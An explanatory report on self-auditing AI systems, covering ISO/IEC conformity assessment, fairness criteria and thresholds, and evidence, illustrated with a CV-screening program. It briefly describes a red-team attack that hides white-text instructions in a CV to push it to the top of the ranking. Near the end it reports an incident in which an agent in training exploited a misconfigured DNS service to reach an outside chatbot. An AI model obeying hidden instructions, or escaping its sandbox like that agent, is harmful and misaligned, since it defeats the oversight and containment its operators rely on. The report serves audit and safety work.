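# Self-auditing of AI systems: what organisations need, and what conformity assessment frameworks contribute

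## What counts as auditing one's own AI system

A self-audit of an AI system is a systematic, evidence-based examination of the system against stated criteria, carried out by the organisation that makes or uses it. It draws on the older practices of internal auditing, in which a company's own auditors check whether its departments follow its rules, and product testing, in which a manufacturer tests its own products against technical standards before selling them. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) maintains a settled vocabulary for both practices, partly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Writers on AI use the same words more loosely, and "audit" can mean anything from a regulator's inspection to a quick benchmark test.

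A CV-screening system illustrates most of the distinctions. Suppose a software company sells a program that scores job applications and gives a recruiter a ranked shortlist, and a supermarket chain uses it to hire staff. Under the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, the software company is the provider, the party that places a system on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The supermarket chain is the deployer, the party that uses a system under its own authority. The program is a high-risk system, meaning one that the Act subjects to its fullest requirements because of its use or the product it belongs to. Hiring is one of the uses the Act lists.

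Organisations audit themselves partly because the law gives them little choice. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the main duties for the listed high-risk uses now apply from 2 December 2027, and the provider of a hiring system may assess its own conformity with them under the Act's internal control procedure. Customers also press organisations to audit themselves. IT Brief New Zealand says firms that sell into Europe are under pressure to turn legal obligations into internal processes that will withstand a conformity assessment, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists investors and insurers among those who need reliable ways to check that promised safeguards exist. Companies also want to find faults before release. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes internal teams checking source code,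 training data and model quality before the company decides whether to deploy. It warns that when an outside audit comes only after deployment, harm can spread before anyone repairs the cause.

### Trustworthiness as something to verify

The criteria in a self-audit usually concern trustworthiness. ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), a vocabulary for information technology in general, defines this as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way. Verifiability includes being measurable and demonstrable by objective evidence, which makes the term narrower than its everyday sense. A screening program may treat every applicant well, but it falls short of the definition if its maker kept no logs or test data, because nobody can show that it does.

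Trustworthiness in this sense comprises several properties. The vocabulary lists fifteen as examples, including accuracy, reliability, robustness, privacy and transparency. It also lists controllability, which lets a human or other external agent intervene in a system's functioning and is close to what AI policy calls human oversight. Which properties matter depends on the product and the setting. Fairness is not among the fifteen, which will seem odd to readers from AI ethics, but the list is open and others have added it. Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, start from the ISO/IEC definition and include fairness as one of eight dimensions, covering unequal performance or harm across groups and contexts.

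The definition does not specify whose expectations count. The supermarket chain expects a usable shortlist by Monday. An applicant with a two-year gap in her employment history expects the program not to discard her for it. The program can verifiably meet the first expectation and fail the second, so somebody has to choose which expectations become criteria, and in a self-audit the organisation being audited makes that choice.

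### Audit, assessment, certification, attestation

ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process of obtaining objective evidence and evaluating it to determine how far the audit criteria are met. Auditors compare the evidence with the criteria to produce findings, then consider all the findings and the purpose of the audit to reach an overall conclusion.

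ISO's definition of an audit as "independent" still allows self-audits, since a note to it recognises internal audits, which an organisation conducts itself or has someone conduct on its behalf. "Independent" here means independent of the work under audit. Under the 2018 edition of the guidelines, internal auditors were to be independent of the function they audit if practicable, although small organisations might not manage this fully. Some writers on AI want a stricter usage. Brundage and colleagues reserve the term "frontier AI auditing" for verification by third parties, and they think outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework". Their objection is about how much outsiders should believe a company's findings about itself. The word "audit" is still useful for distinguishing a company's methodical examination of its own system from a careless one.

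Conformity assessment is a broader term than auditing. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the standard vocabulary of the field, defines it as the demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled, where a specified requirement is a need or expectation that someone has stated. The object can be a product, a process, a person, a claim or almost anything else. Auditing, testing and inspection are all ways of finding out whether the object meets the requirements. The word "assessment" alone has a looser meaning. ISO and IEC largely leave it to ordinary usage, noting only that accreditation uses the word for its audit process. A document titled "AI risk assessment" may therefore consist entirely of forecasts about what could go wrong, without comparing anything with a requirement.

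Attestation comes at the end of the process. An audit determines the extent to which the object meets the requirements. Someone must then decide, yes or no, whether the evidence demonstrates that the object fulfils them. Attestation means issuing a statement that it does, so a conformity assessment that ends in failure includes no attestation.

An attestation is called a declaration when the organisation responsible for the object issues it, and certification when an independent body does. The software company can therefore declare that its screening program meets a standard but cannot certify it, which makes the common phrase "self-certification" a contradiction in this vocabulary. Accreditation is an attestation about the assessors, for example that a certification body is competent and impartial. ISO/IEC caution that the assurance these attestations provide is not in itself a legal guarantee.

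### The three parties

A first-party activity is performed by the provider of the object, or by the organisation that is itself the object. A second party has a user's interest in the object. A third party is independent of the provider and has no such interest. The software company acts as a first party when it tests its own screening program. The supermarket chain acts as a second party if it tries the program out before signing a contract. A certification body with no stake in either business would be a third party.

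These labels depend on the auditor's relation to what is being audited, so the same firm can conduct both first-party and second-party audits. Suppose the chain audits how its own stores use the program, including whether recruiters ever open the applications that the program ranked low. That audit is first-party because it examines the chain's own hiring process. If the chain's auditors examine the program itself, the audit is second-party because the chain is a user of another company's product. A deployer's self-audit commonly combines the two, and the deployer usually knows much less about the program than about its own recruiters.

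A regulator's inspection is not a self-audit, but ISO sources differ on whether it is second-party or third-party. The ISO/IEC vocabulary gives regulators who enforce consumer protection law as an example of a second party, because they represent users' interests, while ISO classes regulatory audits as third-party.

### From selection to surveillance

Conformity assessment standards divide the work into stages, and ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2025), a draft revision of the guidance on assessment schemes, describes each one. The selection stage covers planning and preparation, including sampling. For the screening program, the software company's auditors would specify which version they are examining and what requirement it must meet, for example that it shortlist women at no less than four-fifths of the rate for men with comparable qualifications. They would then draw a sample, perhaps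 3,000 past applications to the supermarket chain.

Determination means gathering information about whether the object meets the requirement. The auditors run the program on the sample, read the design documents and talk to the engineers. If the program shortlists 30 per cent of the men and 27 per cent of the comparable women, the ratio is 0.9, above the limit of 0.8.

The next step is review, in which someone considers whether the earlier work was suitable, adequate and effective. The reviewer might ask whether the auditors tested the version that customers receive, or whether applications to a supermarket chain can show how the program will treat applicants for nursing posts. Someone then makes the decision, which the draft calls the defining activity of conformity assessment, though the same person may review and decide at the same time. If the decision is favourable, the company can issue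 its declaration.

The review is important because, as the ISO/IEC draft makes explicit, test results pertain only to the items tested, whereas the statement of conformity can cover the entire object. The ratio of 0.9 was calculated from 3,000 applications, but the declaration covers the whole program, including how it handles applications that nobody has yet written. Only the reviewer's judgement that the sample and methods were good enough justifies extending the result that far, and in a self-audit the reviewer and the testers may well answer to the same managers.

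Surveillance means systematically repeating assessment activities to keep the statement valid. A scheme can also give the statement an expiry date and require a new assessment after it. Under the draft, surveillance is needed for objects that can change significantly over time. A screening program is such an object because the provider updates the model and the mix of applicants shifts. If the ratio is 0.7 in a later assessment, the company can suspend its declaration while it investigates, or withdraw it.

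A conformity assessment scheme is the set of rules that define the object, requirements and methods of an assessment. An organisation can write its own scheme or adopt a shared procedure such as capAI, which is voluntary and designed for AI systems. General guidance on building schemes for AI is still in preparation. ISO/IEC's draft guidance, *Information technology* (2026), was open for public comment until 3 November 2026.

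### Five hard cases

An audit differs from other kinds of checking in having criteria stated beforehand, evidence, a judge other than the maker, and a recorded conclusion. Several familiar activities have some of these features.

| Activity | Stated criteria | Evidence | Judge other than the maker | Recorded conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development team's benchmark run | Often no pass mark | Yes | No | A score only |
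| Red-team exercise | Seldom | Yes, of failures | Often | A list of failures |
| Completed ethics checklist | Yes, but vague | No | Usually not | Yes |
| Review by the internal audit department | Yes | Yes | Yes, inside the company | Yes |
| Review by a consultant whom the company pays and instructs | Yes | Yes | Yes, under the company's control | Yes |

In the benchmark run, the development team tries the screening program on 2,000 applications held back from training, and the program agrees with experienced recruiters on 91 per cent of them. This counts as testing, which ISO/IEC define as determining a characteristic of the object according to a procedure. But nobody had said how much agreement was enough, and if the recruiters favoured men, agreeing with them so often would be a fault. Raza and colleagues argue that benchmark scores alone are not enough to judge trustworthiness. Their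 framework requires a confidence interval for every score and a check for contamination, the leaking of test items into training data. A contamination level of 0.40 or more voids the benchmark. Even a sound score is only one piece of evidence. It becomes part of a self-audit once someone has set a pass mark in advance and a person outside the team decides what the result means for the system.

In a red-team exercise, people deliberately try to make the system fail. A tester might hide white text in a CV that tells the program to rank it first. If the trick works, the evidence is hard to dispute, and the testers often come from outside the development team. The exercise usually lacks a criterion, however. Red-teamers look for whatever they can find, so a week without discoveries may mean a robust program or unimaginative testers. The same attack would yield a finding if the company first stated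 a requirement, for instance that hidden text must never move an application up by more than five places in any of 200 prepared CVs.

A completed ethics checklist can look more like an audit than either of these because it has questions, answers and a signature, but it contains no evidence. ISO accepts statements of fact as audit evidence only if they are verifiable and relevant to the criteria, and a tick beside "Have you considered bias?" gives nobody anything to verify. The form could serve as the record of a real audit if each tick pointed to a test report and someone outside the team read and judged the reports. Conversely, Brundage and colleagues worry that even third-party audits may decay into a checkbox exercise.

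An audit by the internal audit department normally has all four features, but it may examine the company's procedures rather than the screening program. ISO wrote its auditing guidelines for management systems, the policies and processes through which an organisation pursues its objectives. It permits their use for other audits if the organisation gives special consideration to the competence needed. An internal auditor may truthfully conclude that the development team ran every bias test on schedule and filed the results, without asking whether the results were any good. To count as an audit of the screening program, the audit must include some criteria about what the program does to applications.

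ISO/IEC classify an activity as first-party even when an external body performs it, provided that body acts on behalf of the provider and under its control. Their example is an internal audit by a consultant who does not belong to the organisation. Payment alone does not make an audit first-party, since certification bodies also charge the companies they certify (an arrangement that Brundage and colleagues regard as a problem in its own right). The test is whether the company has control, for example whether it can dictate the criteria or have the conclusion softened before the report is final. A consultant who works on those terms is carrying out a self-audit, possibly a very good one. If the software company then advertises its program as "independently audited", it is claiming a third-party result that it does not have.

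## Criteria: turning trustworthiness into requirements that can be checked

An audit criterion has to be precise enough for evidence to show whether the system meets it. An auditor cannot compare a principle such as "hiring software should treat applicants fairly" with a test result. To turn that principle into a criterion for the CV-screening program, somebody has to decide which applicants to compare, what to count, which data to use and how large a difference is too large.

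AI ethics guidelines seldom turn values into requirements that can be checked. By 2020 there were well over a hundred sets of guidelines, according to the AI Ethics Impact Group's *From Principles to Practice* (2020). Nearly all named similar values, such as privacy and transparency, but left unclear how an organisation should put them into practice. The group, run by the German engineering association VDE with the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a foundation, proposed a way to break such values down until someone can check them.

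### From value to threshold

The group's VCIO model is named after its four levels: values, criteria, indicators and observables. A value is a general ethical concern, such as justice. A criterion defines what would fulfil or violate the value. People can seldom observe directly whether a system satisfies a criterion, so they need an indicator, a sign that they can monitor. An observable is what they record about the indicator, as a quantity or a grade. "Criterion" has a looser sense here than in auditing. One of the group's criteria for justice is "participatory procedures", which nobody could test without first defining indicators and observables for it.

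For the screening program, the value might be fairness, and the criterion might be that the program must not disadvantage women relative to equally qualified men. The indicator could be the shortlisting rate for women divided by the rate for comparable men. The observable would be the 0.9 that the auditors obtained from their sample of 3,000 applications. To judge whether 0.9 is good enough, they need a threshold, here the company's limit of 0.8. The VCIO model has no separate level for thresholds. Its observables are mostly graded answers, and someone still has to set the lowest acceptable grade.

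No level follows logically from the one above it. The AI Ethics Impact Group regards each step down as a new value judgement that people must justify, and borrows an example from the philosopher Christoph Hubig. Everyone wants a lake to have good water, but people who drink from it care about drinking-water quality, while people who fish in it care about how well it feeds the fish. The phosphate concentration is an indicator for both, but a low concentration suits the drinkers better than the fish. Measuring the phosphate more precisely would not show which concentration is right.

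An organisation with dozens of indicators must also decide how one bad result affects the rating. The group proposed a label like the one for energy efficiency, with a letter for each value, and compared two ways of arriving at the letter. The first averages the results, as with school marks, so a B in one maths test makes up for a D in another. The second is used for water quality, where a bad phosphate level lowers the rating however good the salt level is. The group preferred the second method for AI, because checking a system for bias achieves nothing if nobody then deals with the bias.

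VDE's later specification, *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (Hauschke and Hildebrandt, 2022), mostly uses averages. It converts the grades A to G into scores from 0 to 6 and rounds their average. Three As and a G average 1.5, which rounds to 2, a C. Some indicators are negative anchors, and a G on any of these gives the whole criterion a G. The choice of anchors therefore determines which failures an organisation can offset with better grades elsewhere.

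The AI Ethics Impact Group makes the grade a system needs depend on its application, because the same recommendation algorithm could pick clothing adverts or control access to medicines. It sorts applications into five classes by how severe the harm could be and how much the people affected depend on the decision. The classes run from class 0, which needs no ethical scrutiny, to class 4, where nobody should use an algorithmic decision system at all.

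Martin, Schmidt and Hillerbrand (2025), in *Implementing AI ethics*, argue that indicators must change with a system's context, even when developers start from a common blueprint. They added a level of principles (rules for action) between values and criteria, and applied the extended model to a robot that surveys radiological hazards and to a face-swapping program.

### ALTAI and the Fraunhofer catalogue

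Organisations can start from an existing list instead of building such a chain from scratch. Two of the best known in Europe, ALTAI and the Fraunhofer AI Assessment Catalogue, predate the final AI Act, and neither is a legal test.

ALTAI, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, appeared in 2020. It came from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the European Commission had set up and which had published non-binding ethics guidelines the year before. The guidelines contain seven requirements:

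- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental wellbeing
- accountability

ALTAI turns these into checklists of questions, which an organisation answers about its own system.

Questions help teams notice what they have overlooked. A team that has thought only about accuracy will see from the heading on societal wellbeing that it has missed something. But questions are much less useful for producing findings, because a bare "yes", like a tick on any ethics checklist, gives an auditor nothing to verify.

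Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods*, also consider self-assessment of this kind too subjective. They arrange the components of trustworthiness as a network and calculate scores with PageRank and TrustRank, algorithms best known for ranking web pages. The calculation is repeatable, but people still have to choose the components and the links between them, so they make much of the judgement before the calculation starts. The network is built on the seven requirements. An organisation can similarly use ALTAI today to identify which subjects need criteria, and then write the criteria itself.

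The Fraunhofer catalogue, *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), goes much further towards checkable requirements. It divides trustworthiness into six dimensions: reliability, fairness, data protection, transparency, safety and security, and autonomy and control, which concerns how tasks are divided between people and the system. Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute, first published the catalogue in German in 2021.

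Assessment begins with a protection requirement analysis, a method taken from German IT security practice. For each dimension, the assessor estimates how much damage a failure could do and rates the need for protection as low, medium or high. If the rating is low, the assessor does not examine that dimension further. For example, the assessor can skip fairness for a program that predicts machine failures, but the need for protection is high if the program decides on university admissions. Reliability is the only dimension that can never be rated low. Poretschkin and colleagues argue that if it did not matter whether a system was right, its owner could replace it with one that produced random outputs.

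For the remaining dimensions, the assessor analyses the specific risks, sets objectives and translates them into criteria, with numbers where possible. In the second phase, the organisation lists the measures it has taken and argues from them that the system meets the criteria. These measures may concern the data, the AI component, the software around it or the system's operation. Each measure needs a specified kind of evidence, which may be documentation, a test report, a process description or a combination. The documentation must let a competent outsider understand why the measure works.

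For example, the fairness chapter requires the software company to identify the groups at risk, starting with those that German equal-treatment law protects, and write down which differences in treatment are acceptable. The catalogue suggests that insurers may have good reason to charge by age, but should not charge men and women differently for car insurance. The company then picks a measure of fairness from a list of 19 definitions, or justifies a different one, and sets a target interval and gives reasons for it. It must report how the program performs against that interval on data not used in training, and explain how the program will be monitored in use.

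A system can miss a target and still pass. The assessor records the discrepancy, judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and may tolerate a gap if a trade-off with another dimension makes it unavoidable. This allowance is realistic because greater transparency, for example, can help attackers. But it is also a weak point in a self-audit, where the managers who missed the target may be the ones who judge whether the gap is tolerable.

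*Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) describes the catalogue as the most comprehensive guideline for trustworthy AI, but as cumbersome for practitioners. The catalogue has over 100 pages, and a developer looking for guidance on data must consult all six dimensions. Poretschkin and colleagues wrote the catalogue partly to help companies prepare the technical documentation set out in the Commission's draft AI Act, so its references to the law are out of date, but its method is less dated. Hauschke and Hildebrandt adapted their definition of an AI application from the catalogue, and VDE still promotes their specification as a way to demonstrate trustworthiness. An organisation can still use the catalogue as a template for its argument, provided it takes the legal requirements from the Act itself.

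### When fairness measures conflict

The Fraunhofer catalogue requires a company to explain how it deals with conflicting definitions of fairness. A calculation shows why. Suppose the screening program handles 1,000 applicants from each of two groups. Half the applicants in group A are qualified for the job, but only a quarter of those in group B are. In both groups, the program accepts 80 per cent of the qualified applicants and 10 per cent of the unqualified ones.

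| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 500 | 250 |
| Unqualified applicants | 500 | 750 |
| Qualified and accepted | 400 | 200 |
| Unqualified and accepted | 50 | 75 |
| Selection rate | 45% | 27.5% |
| Share of accepted applicants who are qualified | 89% | 73% |

The program meets the criterion of equal error rates, often called equalised odds, because group membership doesn't change the chance of acceptance for qualified applicants or for unqualified ones. It fails the four-fifths rule, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978 as a rule of thumb for spotting possible discrimination in hiring. This rule compares the selection rates of all applicants in each group and treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Here the ratio is 27.5 to 45, or 0.61. The program also fails a test of equal precision, which compares the shares of accepted applicants who are qualified.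 These shares are 89 and 73 per cent, and a recruiter who noticed the gap might start to distrust the program's recommendations for group B.

The conflict arises because the groups contain different shares of qualified applicants. Each group's selection rate follows from the formula:

selection rate = (share qualified × 0.8) + (share unqualified × 0.1)

If the program accepts 80 per cent of qualified applicants and 10 per cent of unqualified applicants in both groups, the group with the larger share of qualified applicants will have the higher selection rate. The groups' selection rates could be equal only if the program accepted qualified and unqualified applicants equally often, which would make it useless for telling them apart.

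Precision, the share of accepted applicants who are qualified, also differs between the groups. A qualified applicant is eight times as likely to be accepted as an unqualified one, so acceptance multiplies the odds of being qualified by eight. In group A the odds rise from 1:1 to 8:1, a precision of 89 per cent. In group B they rise from 1:3 to 8:3, a precision of 73 per cent. With equal error rates, a program that accepts some qualified applicants can have equal precision in these groups only if it never accepts an unqualified one.

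Attempts to repair the program make the conflict clearer. To satisfy the four-fifths rule by accepting more people from group B, it would have to accept 360 instead of 275, but only 50 of the applicants it rejected there are qualified. At least 35 of the 85 extra people would therefore be unqualified, and the error rates would no longer be equal. Equalising precision instead, by accepting only 25 unqualified people from group B, would cut that group's selection rate to 22.5 per cent and the ratio to 0.5. The program could pass both the four-fifths rule and the test of equal error rates by accepting 35 per cent of unqualified applicants in each group instead of 10, but it would then be considerably less accurate.

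The software company's own criterion looks like the four-fifths rule, but it compares women with men "with comparable qualifications", which changes the result. Among qualified applicants in the example, the ratio is 80 to 80, or 1.0, so the program passes easily.

Experts on turning values into measurements can also overlook the problem. In the AI Ethics Impact Group's sample table for justice, the best answer to a question about bias in training data is that "demographic parity, equality of odds and opportunities are ensured". Demographic parity means equal selection rates, so no useful program could meet all these criteria for groups A and B. The group did present its tables as work in progress.

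There are good reasons for each choice. Equal error rates give qualified applicants the same chance whatever their group, but only if the label "qualified" is accurate. If the label comes from past recruiters who undervalued people in group B, some of the 750 "unqualified" applicants were good candidates, and the error rates only look equal. Selection rates do not depend on the label, which helps when a company doubts its records, but they can make a program look unfair when they differ only because fewer applicants in one group hold a licence the job requires. Equal precision matters most to the supermarket chain, which wants a recommendation to mean the same thing for every applicant.

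More testing would only make the percentages more exact. Before testing, the company has to choose a criterion and justify it by reference to the law and the people the program's errors would hurt.

### Who sets the threshold, and when

The frameworks leave organisations to set many of the criteria themselves. Poretschkin and colleagues set no minimum values and instead require the organisation to justify its target intervals, because a limit that suits one application would be too lax or too strict for another. For example, software that suggests how to complete a handwritten word can acceptably be wrong more often than software that verifies signatures on contracts.

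Hauschke and Hildebrandt also set no minimum grade and leave that decision to companies, users or governments. Their grades for fairness metrics depend on whether a company has such metrics and how it developed them. One metric earns an E and several earn a D. For an A, the company must, among other things, develop the metrics with the groups concerned, match them to its definition of fairness and document them publicly. A program could therefore get an A with a selection ratio of 0.61 or 0.3. The same fairness chapter does set numerical limits for renewable energy, which must make up at least 80 per cent of a data centre's supply for a C.

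Raza and colleagues fix more in advance. They convert test results into bands from 0 (unacceptable) to 4 (excellent), and certain bad results override the rest. For example, an unsafe-action rate of 0.20 or more puts the whole safety dimension in band 0. They prescribe no weights for combining the dimensions, but an evaluator who wants a weighted summary must declare and justify the weights before scoring. Fixed limits make systems easier to compare and make it harder to argue for exceptions. But these limits have not yet been validated empirically across different uses, so an organisation that adopts the 0.20 figure needs its own justification for it.

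Legislators may also leave criteria undefined. Thelisson and Verma (2024) noted in *Conformity assessment under the EU AI act general approach* that the draft Act called for "suitable" risk management measures without defining "suitable". They expected technical standards to clarify the term. Where neither a law nor a standard specifies a number, the organisation sets its own.

An organisation that sets its own threshold has an interest in a lenient one. The software company would like a limit that its program already meets, and applicants have no say unless the company consults them. Hauschke and Hildebrandt give their highest grade only to a definition of fairness that a company develops with the people the system is meant for and with marginalised groups. Consultation does not guarantee a good threshold, but it can bring out objections that the developers would not think of.

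The company also has to set the criterion and its threshold before it sees the results. Suppose it tests first and obtains the figures in the table. Its managers could then search the catalogue's 19 definitions for one the system meets, such as equal error rates, and adopt that as their criterion. Or they could keep the selection ratio and set the limit at 0.6, which the system's 0.61 just clears. Either way, the report could truthfully state a criterion, present evidence and record a pass, but the pass would be worthless because the managers could have found a criterion to fit almost any result.

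A threshold chosen in advance can still leave room for manoeuvre. Suppose that the auditors test the program on 100 men and 100 women, and it shortlists 30 of the men and 25 of the women. The ratio is 0.83, a pass. With two fewer women on the shortlist it would have been 0.77, a fail. The criterion should therefore specify the size of the sample and how to treat uncertainty. A usable version might read:

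> Version 4.2 of the program must be tested on at least 3,000 applications for supermarket jobs from the past year. Among applicants with comparable qualifications, the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of women's to men's shortlisting rates must be at least 0.8.

On these terms, the earlier ratio of 0.9 would pass only narrowly. If the sample of 3,000 had equal numbers of men and women, the interval would run from about 0.80 to 1.01.

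Sometimes a test shows that the criterion itself was a mistake, perhaps because it lumped together applicants for very different jobs. The company can then change the criterion without making the audit meaningless, as long as it keeps the old criterion and result on file, gives a reason for the change that does not depend on the result, and retests the program on new applications.

### Human oversight and effects on society

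Auditors have too few measures of human oversight, unlike fairness, for which they have too many. The obvious measure is how often the supermarket chain's recruiters overrule the program's ranking. If they do so in 2 per cent of cases, the program may be excellent, or the recruiters may be approving whatever it proposes. No threshold for the override rate can distinguish between these explanations.

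One solution is to check the arrangements for oversight. Hauschke and Hildebrandt grade how well a person can take over from a system while it is running. An A requires a documented test of the handover across the full range of operation, and a D means the designers provided for a handover but nobody tested it. An auditor can verify the grade from records. The grade shows that a person could take over, but not that anyone would notice when they needed to.

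Raza and colleagues rate a system's oversight no higher than band 1 if it scores below 0.80 on "confirmation-gating", broadly a measure of whether it waits for human approval before acting. But a system can wait for approval every time while the person in charge approves everything without reading it.

A more demanding criterion would test the people and the program together. The chain could slip 50 strong applications with undeservedly low rankings into the recruiters' normal work and require them to catch at least 40. The test would have to be unannounced, because recruiters who knew about it would probably look harder than usual. Poretschkin and colleagues stress that, as part of oversight, people must not become so dependent on a system that they cannot switch it off. This test would not check that, but the chain could do so by hiring without the program for a week.

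Effects on society are even harder to reduce to a threshold. If many employers bought the same hiring program, they might all reject an applicant with a gap in her employment history, and a test at one company would never reveal the pattern. Poretschkin and colleagues acknowledge that AI may erode workers' skills and blur responsibility for decisions, but they leave these issues out of their catalogue. Hauschke and Hildebrandt instead grade how broadly a company considers its system's effects, giving the highest grade to one that considers direct users, other people affected by the deployment and the wider social setting.

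An auditor can check whether a company has carried out such an inquiry and acted on it, even if nobody can measure the effect. But the inquiry could become an end in itself. The AI Ethics Impact Group warns that looking only at processes may invite "fig leaf behaviour", especially from large companies with well-staffed compliance departments, and recommends combining process requirements with requirements for the system.

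Criteria without numbers depend on the assessor's judgement, so an organisation should check how much the result varies between assessors. It can have two people separately assess the same evidence against the same list. Suppose that each marks 40 indicators as satisfied or not satisfied, and they agree on 30, or 75 per cent. If each marked 32 of the 40 as satisfied, that is only slightly better than the 68 per cent agreement expected by chance.

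The failures are more informative. With these totals, both assessors passed 27 indicators and both failed three, so they agreed on only three of the 13 that at least one of them failed. The company needs to tighten the wording of the other ten, or specify the evidence more exactly, before it uses the list in an audit.

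## Evidence: the records, access and tests an audit depends on

Assessors need evidence to compare with a criterion, however precise the criterion is. If the software company has thrown away the test data for its screening program, or cannot tell which version it tested, its auditors have no basis for a finding. Verma and colleagues use "auditability" to mean a system's capacity to be independently examined, and they distinguish it from explainability. Even if nobody can explain why a large model ranked one applicant above another, auditors can establish how it treated 3,000 applicants, provided they have the data, the logs and access to the model.

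### What must exist before the audit starts

An inventory lists the AI systems that an organisation makes or uses, with the owner, supplier and version of each. Suppose the supermarket chain audits the screening program while a regional manager pastes CVs into a general-purpose chatbot and asks for the best five. Without a complete inventory, the chain doesn't know how many hiring systems it has, so it cannot conclude that they all meet its criteria, however well it audited the program. Managers will forget some tools if asked to list them, so the auditors should also check purchase records and software accounts.

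Each system in the inventory needs a specific statement of its intended purpose. "Ranks applications for hourly paid shop work, for a recruiter who reads each application before rejecting it" gives auditors a population to sample and a condition to check, whereas "Ranks job applications" is too vague. Without a specific statement, auditors cannot find that a store is misusing the program when it selects managers with it, or judge whether a test sample is representative.

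Data provenance covers where each dataset came from, who labelled it and what the developers changed. If the company has no record of this, its auditors cannot rule out that the test applications were also in the training data, which would make the program look better than it is. They also cannot tell whether the label "qualified" reflects performance in the job or the opinions of past recruiters. Verma and colleagues report that developers in a fast-moving industry often treat this documentation as optional. They warn that bad labelling then goes unnoticed, especially in datasets from outside vendors.

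The company also has to record each version of the system, including the model, the instructions it receives, the software that reads the CVs and the cut-off score for the shortlist, because a change to any of them can alter who gets an interview. If the ratio of women's to men's shortlisting rates falls from 0.9 in March to 0.7 in June, auditors without version records cannot tell whether the program changed or the applicants did.

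Logs record what the system received, which version handled it, what it produced and what the user did next. Without them, the chain cannot establish how its recruiters use the program, including whether they ever open low-ranked applications. It also cannot reconstruct what happened to the applicant with the two-year gap in her employment history.

Finally, the auditors need a test environment that matches deployment. A model that does well on clean text files may do badly in service because the software that reads PDFs drops the right-hand column of a two-column CV. A test that bypasses the PDF reader supports findings only about the model, not about the program that applicants encounter. *Development of effective methods and tools for the auditing of AI algorithms* (Brand, Hoffmann and Van der Merwe, 2025) quotes European Data Protection Board guidelines that call for auditors to inspect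 a system in its actual implementation and running context, with the specific data it uses.

A company can assemble some of this evidence late. A diligent team might compile an inventory in a month, but it can't recover logs that the system never wrote. Providers of high-risk systems have another reason to start early, because the AI Act requires them to keep technical documentation.

### Documents, tests and records of use

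Documents are evidence of what a company intended, decided and believed it had done. They are often the only evidence of why it chose a threshold or accepted a risk. But a policy that recruiters must read every application doesn't prove that they do. Brand and colleagues describe an audit procedure in which auditors first check the documents against the requirements and then verify them, for example by interviewing the people responsible or reviewing the bias tests.

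Test evidence comes from running the system on chosen cases. Its great advantage is that auditors control the inputs. They can submit the same CV with and without a gap in the employment history, and attribute any consistent difference in the score to the gap. They can also try situations that might not arise in years of normal use. But they cannot learn from these tests how a recruiter working through 400 applications under time pressure uses the ranking.

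Evidence from operation includes logs, complaints, incident reports and outcomes. It concerns real applicants and recruiters, and it can reveal problems that no tester thought of. In hiring, though, the chain can see how well the people it hired do their jobs but not how the people it rejected would have done, so wrongful rejections leave little trace. Complaints may also be few simply because applicants don't know a program ranked them.

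The three kinds of evidence are most useful when auditors compare them. For example, one criterion is that recruiters must notice undeservedly low rankings. The written procedure requires them to look for these, and they catch 45 of the 50 planted applications in the exercise. If the logs show that they open only 2 per cent of low-ranked applications in an ordinary week, the auditors should suspect that somebody warned the recruiters about the exercise.

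### Assurance cases

An assurance case sets out a claim, the evidence for it and the argument that connects the two. The software company might claim that version 4.2 of its program does not disadvantage women who apply for supermarket jobs, and offer the ratio of 0.9 as evidence. It would then have to explain why last year's applications are a fair guide to next year's, and why its measure of "comparable qualifications" is not itself biased against women. Both are further claims that need their own evidence. If nobody had checked the measure of qualifications, the assurance case would show a claim without evidence, a gap that a reader could easily miss in a folder of test reports.

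When the claim is about safety, the document is usually called a safety case. OpenAI has begun to adopt safety cases for its most advanced models. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability.

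OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, covers models from training to public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before release. The review covers the model and its safeguards, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient. Some of the evidence comes from replaying records of work with Codex, the company's coding assistant, which makes the tests more like real use.

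An incident at OpenAI shows why a case should keep its claims separate. On 20 September, an agent in training exploited a misconfigured DNS service, part of the system that translates internet names into addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. The incident would refute a claim that agents in training cannot reach the internet. It would somewhat support a claim that OpenAI notices quickly when they do, but count against a claim that it can stop them promptly. OpenAI now has a central control that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

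A company that writes its own assurance case also chooses the claims, and it may leave out the one that matters, such as a claim about DNS. Such an omission can be harder to suspect when the case is well organised. A partial remedy is for someone who did not write the case to try to refute it, starting with ways the main claim could be false that the case doesn't mention.

### How many tests are enough

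Suppose the auditors submit 300 applications to see whether the program ever loses part of a CV, and it never does. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If the rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of 300 successes in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The auditors can find the highest rate compatible with their result, at 95 per cent confidence, by setting that chance to 5 per cent:

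(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01

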